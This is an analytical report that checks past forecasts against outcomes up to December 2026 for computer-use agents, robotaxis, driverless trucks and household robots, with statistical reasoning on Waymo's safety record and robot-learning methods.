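Figures on how many people use browser and desktop agents are scarce, but early use was disappointing. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that OpenAI's July 2025 launch post for ChatGPT agent showed it booking a trip on Expedia, but few people used the agent. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that agents could make purchases on Shopify and Etsy that autumn, but not yet on DoorDash. Website owners can also refuse to cooperate. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon for users.

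Slowness was another obstacle. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents took longer than people on OSWorld's short tasks. This has changed, at least in simulations. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with the 1.6 hours per task that a skilled person typically needs on the full set.

The promises grew as the scores rose. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented Astra in September 2026 as the start of an era in which nobody has to click or type unless they want to. A month later, OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) described a more modest project with a maker of contract software, which trained agents on that software to learn a company's rules, carry out long procedures and check the results. Agents had lacked much the same abilities in *OSWorld 2.0*.

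The cost of running browser agents is falling fast enough to make wider use likely. OpenAI's *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol* reports that Asana, a work-management company, reduced the cost of its browser agent from roughly $36 a run to an average of $0.47. These were tests, and the savings are useful only if the agent completes its tasks.

### Late, met and unmet

Agents have met the milestone for short desktop tasks. They passed the human baseline between December 2025 and April 2026, depending on whether results that relied on repeated attempts or written code are counted. They reached the 80% forecast in *AI 2027* roughly on schedule.

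Weil's forecast of what ChatGPT would do for ordinary users was still unmet 11 months after its deadline. Agents could fill in some forms and make some bookings in 2025, so Weil was right about what they could do in a demonstration.

The milestone of dependable computer use on long tasks also remains unmet as of December 2026. Even by the more generous estimate, Fable 5.2 leaves more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, and the user has to check every task to find out which ones.

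## Driverless taxis and trucks

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver or safety monitor in the car. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reached this basic milestone in 2020, when it opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix. The failed forecasts were mostly about scale. Companies expected huge fleets by the early 2020s, but Waymo did not reach half a million rides a week until 2026. In November 2026, it also had to take its driverless cars off freeways.

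### Forecasts that fell due

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a mass-produced car with no steering wheel, for ride services | 2021 | Missed: Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Missed: just over 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 |
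| Elon Musk, 2021: Teslas that drive themselves more reliably than people | End of 2021 | Missed: owners still had to supervise |
| Cruise, 2022: $1 billion in annual revenue | 2025 | Missed: General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024 |
| Musk, July 2025: Tesla robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Waymo, 2025: five more US cities | End of 2026 | Met, with several cities to spare |
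| Waymo, 2025: a million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Unlikely: just over half that in mid-November |

Roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had target dates up to 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that all 18 had missed their dates and that none had come true since.

Musk had also promised more than a million robotaxis by 2020. Tesla's paid service began in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. In October Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year, and in November he said it would double, which would make about 60. He also named six more cities for 2025, but Tesla had not opened a robotaxi service in any of them by the end of the year. Brooks wrote in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January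 1, 2018 Predictions*, that Tesla's taxis all still had a human driver, either in the car or in a chase car right behind it. A driverless taxi with a chase car still needs as many staff as an ordinary taxi.

General Motors' Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in central San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet to the kerb. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash, and the company stopped operating within weeks. General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later, citing the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash started Cruise's collapse, but a more profitable business might have survived it.

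### A sceptic's record

Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year, so they are wrong only if it happens sooner.

Rodney Brooks predicted that no major US city would have even a restricted driverless taxi service before 2021. Waymo's Phoenix service opened a few months before then, though it covered the suburbs rather than the city itself. Brooks also predicted that such services would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025 and 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo passed the ten-city mark in 2026.

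In mid-2026 Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and did not believe it could then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo nearly tripled in 2026, so the remaining jump is smaller than he assumed. Several of the 100 biggest cities are also suburbs of others, and Waymo serves Phoenix, Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, all on the list, as one area. The prediction will probably hold, but it is less certain than he suggests.

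Brooks's worst prediction was that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he was writing that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He has not marked the prediction wrong, because remote staff help the cars and because Waymo chooses where they stop, which is rarely right at his house.

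The objection about stopping points has some merit, since Brooks did use the word "arbitrary" in his prediction. The objection about remote staff is weaker, because his 2018 wording does not mention them and he has since agreed to count services with remote help towards the 50 cities. By that standard, the 2032 prediction was too pessimistic, though Brooks's forecasts were still far more accurate than the executives'.

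### How a service opens in a city

Staff first drive cars fitted with cameras, radar and laser sensors around the area to build a detailed map of its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The cars then drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel to take over if something goes wrong. Engineers look for local habits and road layouts that the software handles badly. When the company judges the cars safe enough, it removes the specialist and usually carries only its own employees at first.

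Permit requirements vary by state. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and full deployment. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Arizona and Texas have traditionally required much less.

Paid rides also start gradually. Waymo began admitting customers in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, after tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a car. The company then enlarges the areas it already serves, and in late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five of them (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi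 coverage in 5 cities*).

Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's driverless taxis. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look through a car's cameras and send it instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers go out to fix simple problems, earning around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

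Waymo does not publish how often its cars request human help, but Brooks reports a belief that it happens every few miles. Even that rate might be affordable. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so a request every five miles would mean 800,000 a week. If each took 30 seconds, handling them would take about 170 full-time staff, whereas half a million ordinary taxi rides a week need thousands of drivers.

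Relying on staff to help driverless cars is difficult because many cars can send requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked busy junctions. To prevent this, Waymo needs either enough staff for its worst day or cars that send fewer requests, and it chose to reduce the requests.

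### The services compared

| Operator | Area | Vehicles | Rides per week | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 to 15 US metropolitan areas (November 2026) | Nearly 3,800 (June 2026) | More than 500,000 (November 2026) | Nobody in the car; remote help |
| Tesla | Austin (January 2026) | 30 to 60 (late 2025) | Not published | Driver in the car or in a chase car (mid-2026) |
| Zoox (Amazon) | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco (mid-2026) | Not published | Not published | Nobody in the car; remote help |
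| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Mostly large Chinese cities (late 2025) | More than 1,000 (2025) | 250,000 (October 2025) | Nobody in the car; remote help |
| Pony.ai | Four large Chinese cities (late 2025) | Just over 1,000 (end of 2025) | Not published | Nobody in the car; remote help |

The Chinese figures are about a year old, and those fleets have probably grown. Waymo's vehicle count comes from a June recall of nearly 3,800 cars, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). An August 2025 estimate was about 1,800, so the fleet roughly doubled in ten months.

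Sources put the number of Waymo's service areas at 13 (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), 14 (Compton) or 15 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The number of areas is a poor guide to the size of the business. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is probably around two-thirds of its total, so most of its newer cities are still small.

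### The arithmetic of rare events

If a situation arises once every 100,000 miles, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year will encounter it about once every eight years, while Waymo's fleet encounters it about 40 times a week. A failure that no test driver has ever seen can therefore happen regularly once a company has thousands of cars.

American drivers travel about 80 million miles for every road death. If a fleet's rate of fatal crashes is λ per mile, and crashes happen independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A company that has driven n miles with no fatal crash can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n.

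To show a fatal crash rate below one per 80 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 240 million miles (3 × 80 million) without a fatal crash. Every fatal crash raises the required mileage.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below one per 80 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 380 million |
| 2 | 504 million |
| 3 | 620 million |

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. If none had been in a fatal crash, that would have been just enough to show with 95% confidence that their fatal crash rate was below the death rate for human driving. But *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Even if there were no more by June, the 95% upper limit would be one fatal crash per 43 million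 miles, nearly twice the human rate. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare its cars with human drivers on deaths alone.

The same figures cannot show that Waymo is more dangerous either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles gave Waymo a worse record than the average American driver. But a fleet exactly as safe as that driver would have two or more fatal crashes in that distance about 47% of the time.

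The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because the human figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). That crash would add one to Waymo's count.

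The number of miles needed to settle the question depends on how safe the cars are. If Waymo's true rate is half the human one, it will need about 950 million miles with average luck. If its rate is only 20% lower, it will need more than five billion. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, suggests about two billion. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by March (Quartz, 2026), and it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 950 million in late 2029 and two billion in about 2035, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

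Software updates make it harder to test death rates statistically. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the new version might be much worse. At Waymo's current pace, one version would have to run unchanged for more than a year to reach even 240 million miles. Few people would accept a year without improvements, so such a test will probably always cover a mixture of versions.

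### Waymo's injury figures

There have now been enough injury crashes to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large.

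The human rate comes from police records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also increase the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Even without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

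Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the human figures partly addresses this objection. Liu also wants controlled experiments, because Waymo decides what data to release.

Koopman points out that robotaxis are often empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. That must explain some of the difference, but not most of it, because Waymo's cars were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, whom empty seats don't protect. Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that the record includes help from remote staff. This matters for judging the software, but passengers care about the safety of the whole service.

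The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Its researchers removed duplicates from crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The injury figure is almost exactly the same as Waymo's own.

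The results for individual cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, since they cover different crashes and periods, but the measured benefit depends on the method. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the city streets where they operate.

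### Off the freeways

None of this evidence covers freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, and by autumn 2026 it was driving on freeways in five of its service areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered roadworks that were closed to traffic. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides and began a recall, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen such incidents. It changed the software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

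On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the other states too, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company says there were no injuries or collisions. The DMV has not set a date for the cars' return, and Waymo must first show that they can reliably detect roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

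Roadworks are especially difficult for a car that relies on a map, because workers can change the layout overnight and cones override the painted lanes. On a city street, a car that cannot interpret the layout can stop and request help. At 65 miles per hour, it travels about 29 metres every second, and stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous.

### What held robotaxis back

Regulation explains less of the delay than one might expect. Arizona let Waymo carry the public in 2020, but the company took two more years to start in a second city. Texas law did not require a person in the car when Tesla launched in Austin, but Tesla put one there. Regulation has mattered more in California, where the DMV's order is now the immediate obstacle on freeways, though that order followed a fault Waymo had tried and failed to fix.

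That fault is one of several technical limits. Waymo's cars have driven into flood water and past stopped school buses, which led to a recall in December 2025. Liu estimates that about 95% of self-driving cars' failures happen in situations that are routine for people. Brooks once had to stand in front of an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a lorry with an overhanging load outside his house. He thought any human driver would have turned around. Waymo's safety record also includes almost no driving in snow, and its Denver service, which opened in September, is about to go through its first winter.

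Cost has probably limited the size of fleets more than it has limited the number of cities they serve. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. Human taxi drivers also drive empty miles, but a robotaxi company must also pay for the car, its sensors, the depots and the support staff. At the start of 2026 Waymo was earning about $350 million a year, far less than the $5.6 billion it had raised in a single funding round.

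Caution is harder to measure because a careful company and an incapable one can look the same from outside. Waymo was being cautious when it stopped driving on freeways in states where no regulator had ordered it to, though it was responding to a real fault. Cruise's end also gave every operator a reason to go slowly. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. If he is right, forecasts that assumed robotaxis only had to match human drivers were bound to be too early.

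### Trucks

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected that by 2027 machines would be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people, so the forecast is not yet due. It would be met even if no one used the machines.

The companies' own dates were earlier. Aurora, the leading American developer, planned in 2021 to launch driverless trucks by the end of 2023. It began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in May 2025, about 16 months late. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat, though not to drive, at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Another developer, TuSimple, sent a truck along an Arizona highway with nobody aboard in December 2021 but later left the American market. Waymo dropped its truck programme in 2023.

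Driverless freight was still a small business in late 2025. Aurora's trucks ran between depots on fixed highway routes, and Kodiak's carried sand on private roads in a Texas oilfield. Aurora passed 100,000 driverless miles that October. Even with no crashes, that distance would show only that Aurora's crash rate was below one per 33,000 miles.

Long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways, where Waymo's cars have had their worst trouble. Truck drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load and reverse into cramped yards, so automated highway driving could be ready by 2027 even if the job as a whole still can't be automated.

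## Household and general-purpose robots

In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry like a shop worker by early 2022, to build any LEGO set by late 2024, and to outrun the fastest people over 5 km by early 2028. Robots reached the running milestone in April 2026. The other two are still unmet in December 2026, as are most of the promises companies made about humanoid robots.

### What researchers and companies expected

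The laundry question was about a robot that could fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a combined median of 5.6 years from mid-2016, based on 30 answers. The median was 8.4 years for LEGO and 11.8 for the race. AI Impacts separately published the answers of respondents who were asked for a probability. These respondents gave laundry a 55% chance within ten years, LEGO 57.5% and the race 30%.

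Forecasts for laundry folding and LEGO assembly hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents in 2019 gave laundry folding a 55% chance within ten years, or by 2029, and LEGO assembly a 58% chance. Those samples were tiny, at 16 and 22 people, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed far more people in 2023, who still expected laundry folding within ten years.

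Companies gave much shorter deadlines.

| Forecast | Promise | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, April 2022 | Optimus in production in 2023 | Nearly three years late |
| Tesla, January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots built in 2025 | Missed |
| Tesla, January 2025 | First deliveries to other companies in late 2026 | Moved to late 2027 |
| 1X, March 2025 | NEO in at least a few hundred homes by the end of 2025 | Missed: orders opened only in October 2025 |
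| 1X, October 2025 | First US deliveries in 2026 | On sale, but still reliant on remote operators in October 2026 |
| Figure, early 2025 | Up to 100,000 robots shipped in four years | Not due until 2029 |

Tesla started up the production line for its humanoid robot, Optimus, in California in October 2026 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Elon Musk had said in January that the robots were not yet doing a material amount of useful work in Tesla's factories. He attributed the latest delay to the hands, durability and the AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

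The start-up 1X sells NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for private homes, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Buyers pay a $200 deposit, and human operators will at first steer the robot remotely, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. 1X presents this teleoperation as help with difficult jobs, and Stuff points out that it raises the question of who can see and hear what goes on in the house. In October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

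Figure's best-documented job was a single task at one BMW factory, where its robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding during 2025. Figure counted about 1,250 hours of running time.

Industry-wide sales are just as modest. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a robotics company founder's estimate that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. Only a few thousand were actually working, and customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has been selling humanoids longer than anyone, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and one site that a customer has confirmed. It also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the order is from a related company and is for delivery in 2027.

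Brooks mentions a chief executive who predicted that 10% of American households would have humanoid robots by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. To reach that total, annual installations would have to grow about 3.4-fold every year from 20,000 in 2025, even if every robot went to an American home.

### From camera image to motor command

Most robots in recent household tests run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model already trained on internet images and text, so that it can recognise a shirt or a cupboard, and then train it on data from robots.

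*ALOE* (2026), a study of how robots can improve through practice, describes a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. Its model receives images from a camera on each wrist and one on the head, 32 numbers that describe the state of the robot's body, and the instruction "Fold the t-shirt". It outputs 14 numbers for each time step, enough for six joints and a gripper on each arm. The model plans 50 steps ahead, but the robot carries out only the first five before the model receives new images and plans again, so the new plan can allow for changes such as the shirt slipping.

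Many of these models generate movements with a method called flow matching. During training, a program blends a recorded movement A with a set of random numbers ε to get x = (1 − τ)ε + τA, which is pure noise when τ is 0 and the recorded movement when τ is 1. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, the robot starts with new random numbers and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it has a usable movement. Learning the average movement instead would cause problems whenever demonstrators differed. For example, if half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the cup.

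The recorded movements come mainly from teleoperation, and surprisingly few are needed. *ALOE* started with 150 demonstrations. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 6.5 hours of demonstrations for folding clothes. *DeMaVLA* (2026) used 37 hours for shirts, skirts, trousers and towels, more than half of it for shirts. These amounts were enough because the underlying models had already been trained on much larger collections.

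A robot trained to copy people can make a small mistake that puts it in a position no demonstrator was ever in, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the number of mistakes in a task of T steps grows with T². If people also show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, the number grows only with T, a thousandfold difference for a task of 1,000 steps. Developers therefore let the robot try the task, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and add the corrections to the training data. *DeMaVLA* uses this method, known as DAgger.

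Videos of people doing chores are plentiful, but they don't record forces or motor commands. One way to use them is to train a model to predict both what will happen next and what the robot should do. *UniW(A)M* (2026) describes a model that does both and completes 97.5% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark for robots.

Simulation also lets robots practise without breaking anything. In the LeHome Challenge, a garment-folding contest held in 2026, 62 teams first competed on simulated clothes. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the entry that won this round. The network that chose the movements also predicted whether the attempt would succeed, and the system used those predictions to choose between possible movements and catch failures early. Larchenko adjusted the simulated cameras to match the real ones, varied the images heavily, and added human corrections.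 The same entry came second in the final, which used real garments. Skill in simulation evidently carries over to real cloth, though the entry was built in a hurry and Larchenko did not test which parts of it were necessary.

### Why homes are hard

Language models could learn from text that people had already written. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that one person would need 100,000 years to read it. At the end of that year, one of the largest collections of robot data, from the start-up Generalist, held 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. By that measure, language models had more than 3,000 times as much data, though robot collections are growing fast.

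Robots could in principle make up the difference through practice, as AI systems did in coding and mathematics. But a coding agent can run its program thousands of times unattended, whereas in *ALOE* a person had to reset the shirt after every attempt. A robot's mistakes are also harder to detect than a failed software test. Those listed in the study include picking up several layers of cloth at once, shaking the garment repeatedly, and starting to fold before it is flat.

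Picking up several layers is partly a problem of touch. A person can feel whether they are holding one layer or two, but a robot without touch sensors has to judge from images, often with its gripper blocking the view. Glassware and fruit are also difficult to handle without touch, because gripping them even slightly too hard does damage.

In July 2026, 1X showed new hands for its NEO robot. Each has 25 degrees of freedom, including the wrist, compared with about 27 for a human hand (凤凰网科技, *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了*, 2026). Motors pull tendon-like cords, and sensors in the skin measure pressure and sideways force and detect when an object begins to slip. If a grape starts to slide, the robot can turn its fingers instead of squeezing harder. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, argues that even with good hands, the robot needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

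Every home has different furniture, lighting and clutter. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a household robot that could get around a cluttered home with even a single step. For manipulation, the most encouraging result came from Physical Intelligence, a start-up founded by several leading robot-learning researchers. In April 2025 it tested a mobile robot on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink, in three real homes that were not in its training data. Performance in new places improved as the number of training locations rose, and after about 100 locations it was close to that of a model trained in the test location. Paying to collect training data in more homes may therefore solve the problem of unfamiliar homes, although the company's scores included credit for partly finished jobs.

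Wear and cost also matter. Robot arms can last for years. Brooks reports that one of his former company's Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, about 28 times as long as Figure's robots ran at BMW. Hands are more delicate because they have many small moving parts packed closely together and constantly knock against things. A professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* also cites high energy use and limited speed.

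Safety is a particular problem for robots that walk. An ordinary industrial robot has an emergency button that cuts the power, but a balancing robot falls over without power. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it lands with 16 times the energy. Makers have responded with lighter robots. NEO weighs about 30 kg, and Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, repeats the manufacturer's figure of 8 kg for what one arm can hold. Brooks objects that robots this light cannot support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a humanoid at home. Wheels would avoid most of the danger of falling, but the robot could not climb stairs.

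### Laundry and tidying

Robots can now fold laundry without a person at the controls, at least for a while. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had folded unfamiliar garments in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The company had trained it on demonstrations, human corrections and its own practice. This combination more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

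Success rates on other household jobs vary widely. *RxBrain* (2026) reports 100 attempts at each of three tasks on real robot arms. The robots set the table 97% of the time and folded and put away a pair of glasses 95% of the time, but picked up rubbish only 68% of the time. If failures are independent, a robot with those rates would complete all three tasks about 63% of the time.

| Test | Result | Speed | Unseen homes | Teleoperated? |
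|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, November 2025 | Folded laundry for over two hours | No comparison with a shop worker | 1 | No |
| *RxBrain*, July 2026 | 97%, 95% and 68% on three tidying tasks | Not reported | 0 | No |
| *VLA-REPLICA*, May 2026 | Towel folding: 40% in familiar scenes, 0% in changed ones | 90 seconds per attempt | 0 | No |
| NEO, October 2025 | Loaded three items into a dishwasher | 5 minutes | 0 | Yes |

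*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a low-cost test that other laboratories can copy. The towel result in the table is for ACT, an older method, and comes from only five attempts in each condition, so a difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in five. ACT's success rate across all tasks was also lower in changed scenes (8%) than in familiar ones (18%). Newer models are much better, but their tests often don't measure how well they handle unfamiliar scenes. The November 2026 clothes-folding study, for example, moved the objects between training and testing but did not introduce new ones.

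A test with few attempts can miss a high failure rate. *DeMaVLA* gave its robot 20 attempts at each type of garment. Even a perfect score over 20 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. At that rate, a family that washes 30 items a week could find four of them badly folded.

The survey's wording also requires the speed of a shop worker, which none of these studies shows. *DeMaVLA* allowed five minutes per attempt, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) allowed two minutes per attempt at a towel. A practised shop worker can fold a T-shirt in well under half a minute, so a robot could pass either test while working several times slower than a shop worker. The robots may often finish before the limit, but researchers who had matched human speed would presumably have set stricter limits.

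The laundry milestone is therefore unmet nearly five years after its median date, giving a slip ratio of at least 1.9. The task might still be feasible in the survey's sense even though no one has demonstrated it. That is less plausible here than for obscure video games, because several well-funded companies use laundry to show off their robots and would have every reason to publish a robot that kept up with a shop worker. If the milestone covered only quality and not speed, it would be much harder to say whether robots had met it.

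### Any LEGO set

The LEGO task has no speed requirement. The robot has to assemble any set from the pieces and the instructions, using general-purpose hardware. This excludes machines designed for placing bricks and robots that can build only a few simple sets.

The nearest demonstrations fall far short of finishing a LEGO set. In September 2025, Generalist showed two robot arms copying small structures of a few bricks that a person had just built. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* tested a real two-armed robot with LEGO, but the task was to take structures apart and sort the bricks by colour. In July 2026, 1X released a video of NEO's hands building with LEGO. Ulanoff (2026), in *Neo robot hands breakthrough can build LEGOs, unzip jackets*, called the hands among the most human-like on any robot. The video shows what the hands can do at their best, but it gives no success rate.

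If one bad placement ruined the model, a robot building a 1,000-piece brick set would have to place each piece correctly 99.93% of the time to finish half of its attempts. The largest sets have more than 9,000 pieces and would require 99.99%. A robot could remove a misplaced brick and try again, so the real requirement is lower, provided it detects the mistake before building over it. The pieces also have to line up to within a fraction of a millimetre, and pressing one on can knock others off.

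The milestone is two years late, with a slip ratio of at least 1.25. This assessment is less certain than the one on laundry because far fewer people have tried. A company can sell a robot that folds clothes, but hardly anyone would pay for one that assembles toy sets, because people enjoy building them. Reading the instructions is probably no longer the obstacle, so a determined lab might make quick progress on small sets. A robot that can assemble any set still looks unlikely within a year.

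### The running race

The third task was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets. On 19 April 2026 more than 100 humanoids entered a half-marathon in Beijing. The winner, built by the phone maker Honor, steered itself and covered the 21 km in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026). Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds the month before.

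The robot averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per 5 km over a course more than four times that long. The best human time for 5 km on a track is about 12 minutes and 35 seconds.

The result should count even though it came from a different race and Kiplimo was not in it, because the survey question concerns only feasibility, and a robot that can hold this pace for 21 km can surely run 5 km. The 50:26 was set by an autonomous robot, and remote-controlled robots had a separate category, according to *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026). *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) reports that a remote-controlled Honor robot was faster, at 48:19.

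The milestone therefore arrived about two years before its combined median of early 2028, a slip ratio of about 0.84. Respondents asked to name a year had given it even odds of arriving by mid-2026, which was almost exactly right.

Progress was sudden. At the first robot half-marathon, in 2025, only six of the 21 robots finished, and many fell or spun out of control (Smithsonian magazine, 2026). The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds (Yicai, *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids*, 2026). A year later the winning robot was more than three times as fast. Anyone extrapolating from the 2025 race would have expected the milestone to be late.

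### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make computers match adults at board games and intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. The usual explanation is that our ancestors evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless even though they are extremely complex. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so we are worse at it and it feels hard.

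Laundry folding is a good example of the paradox. The 2016 respondents expected robots to fold clothes about four years before AI could write a good school essay, and nearly four decades before it could routinely prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. AI has reached the essay and mathematics milestones, but robots have not yet reached the laundry one.

Running is an exception to Moravec's paradox. Running is as ancient as grasping, and evolution shaped human legs for it, yet a robot beat the best runner alive. The researchers had also expected the race to come after laundry and LEGO, but it came first. The paradox would not have helped them predict the order, because it implies that all three tasks are hard.

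Physical contact varies more in housework than in running. A runner's foot meets the road in nearly the same way thousands of times, and a simulator can model this well enough for a robot to practise millions of strides. A sleeve falls differently every time, and simulators handle cloth less well. Like coding, running is also easier to score automatically than housework, since a computer can measure speed and detect a fall.

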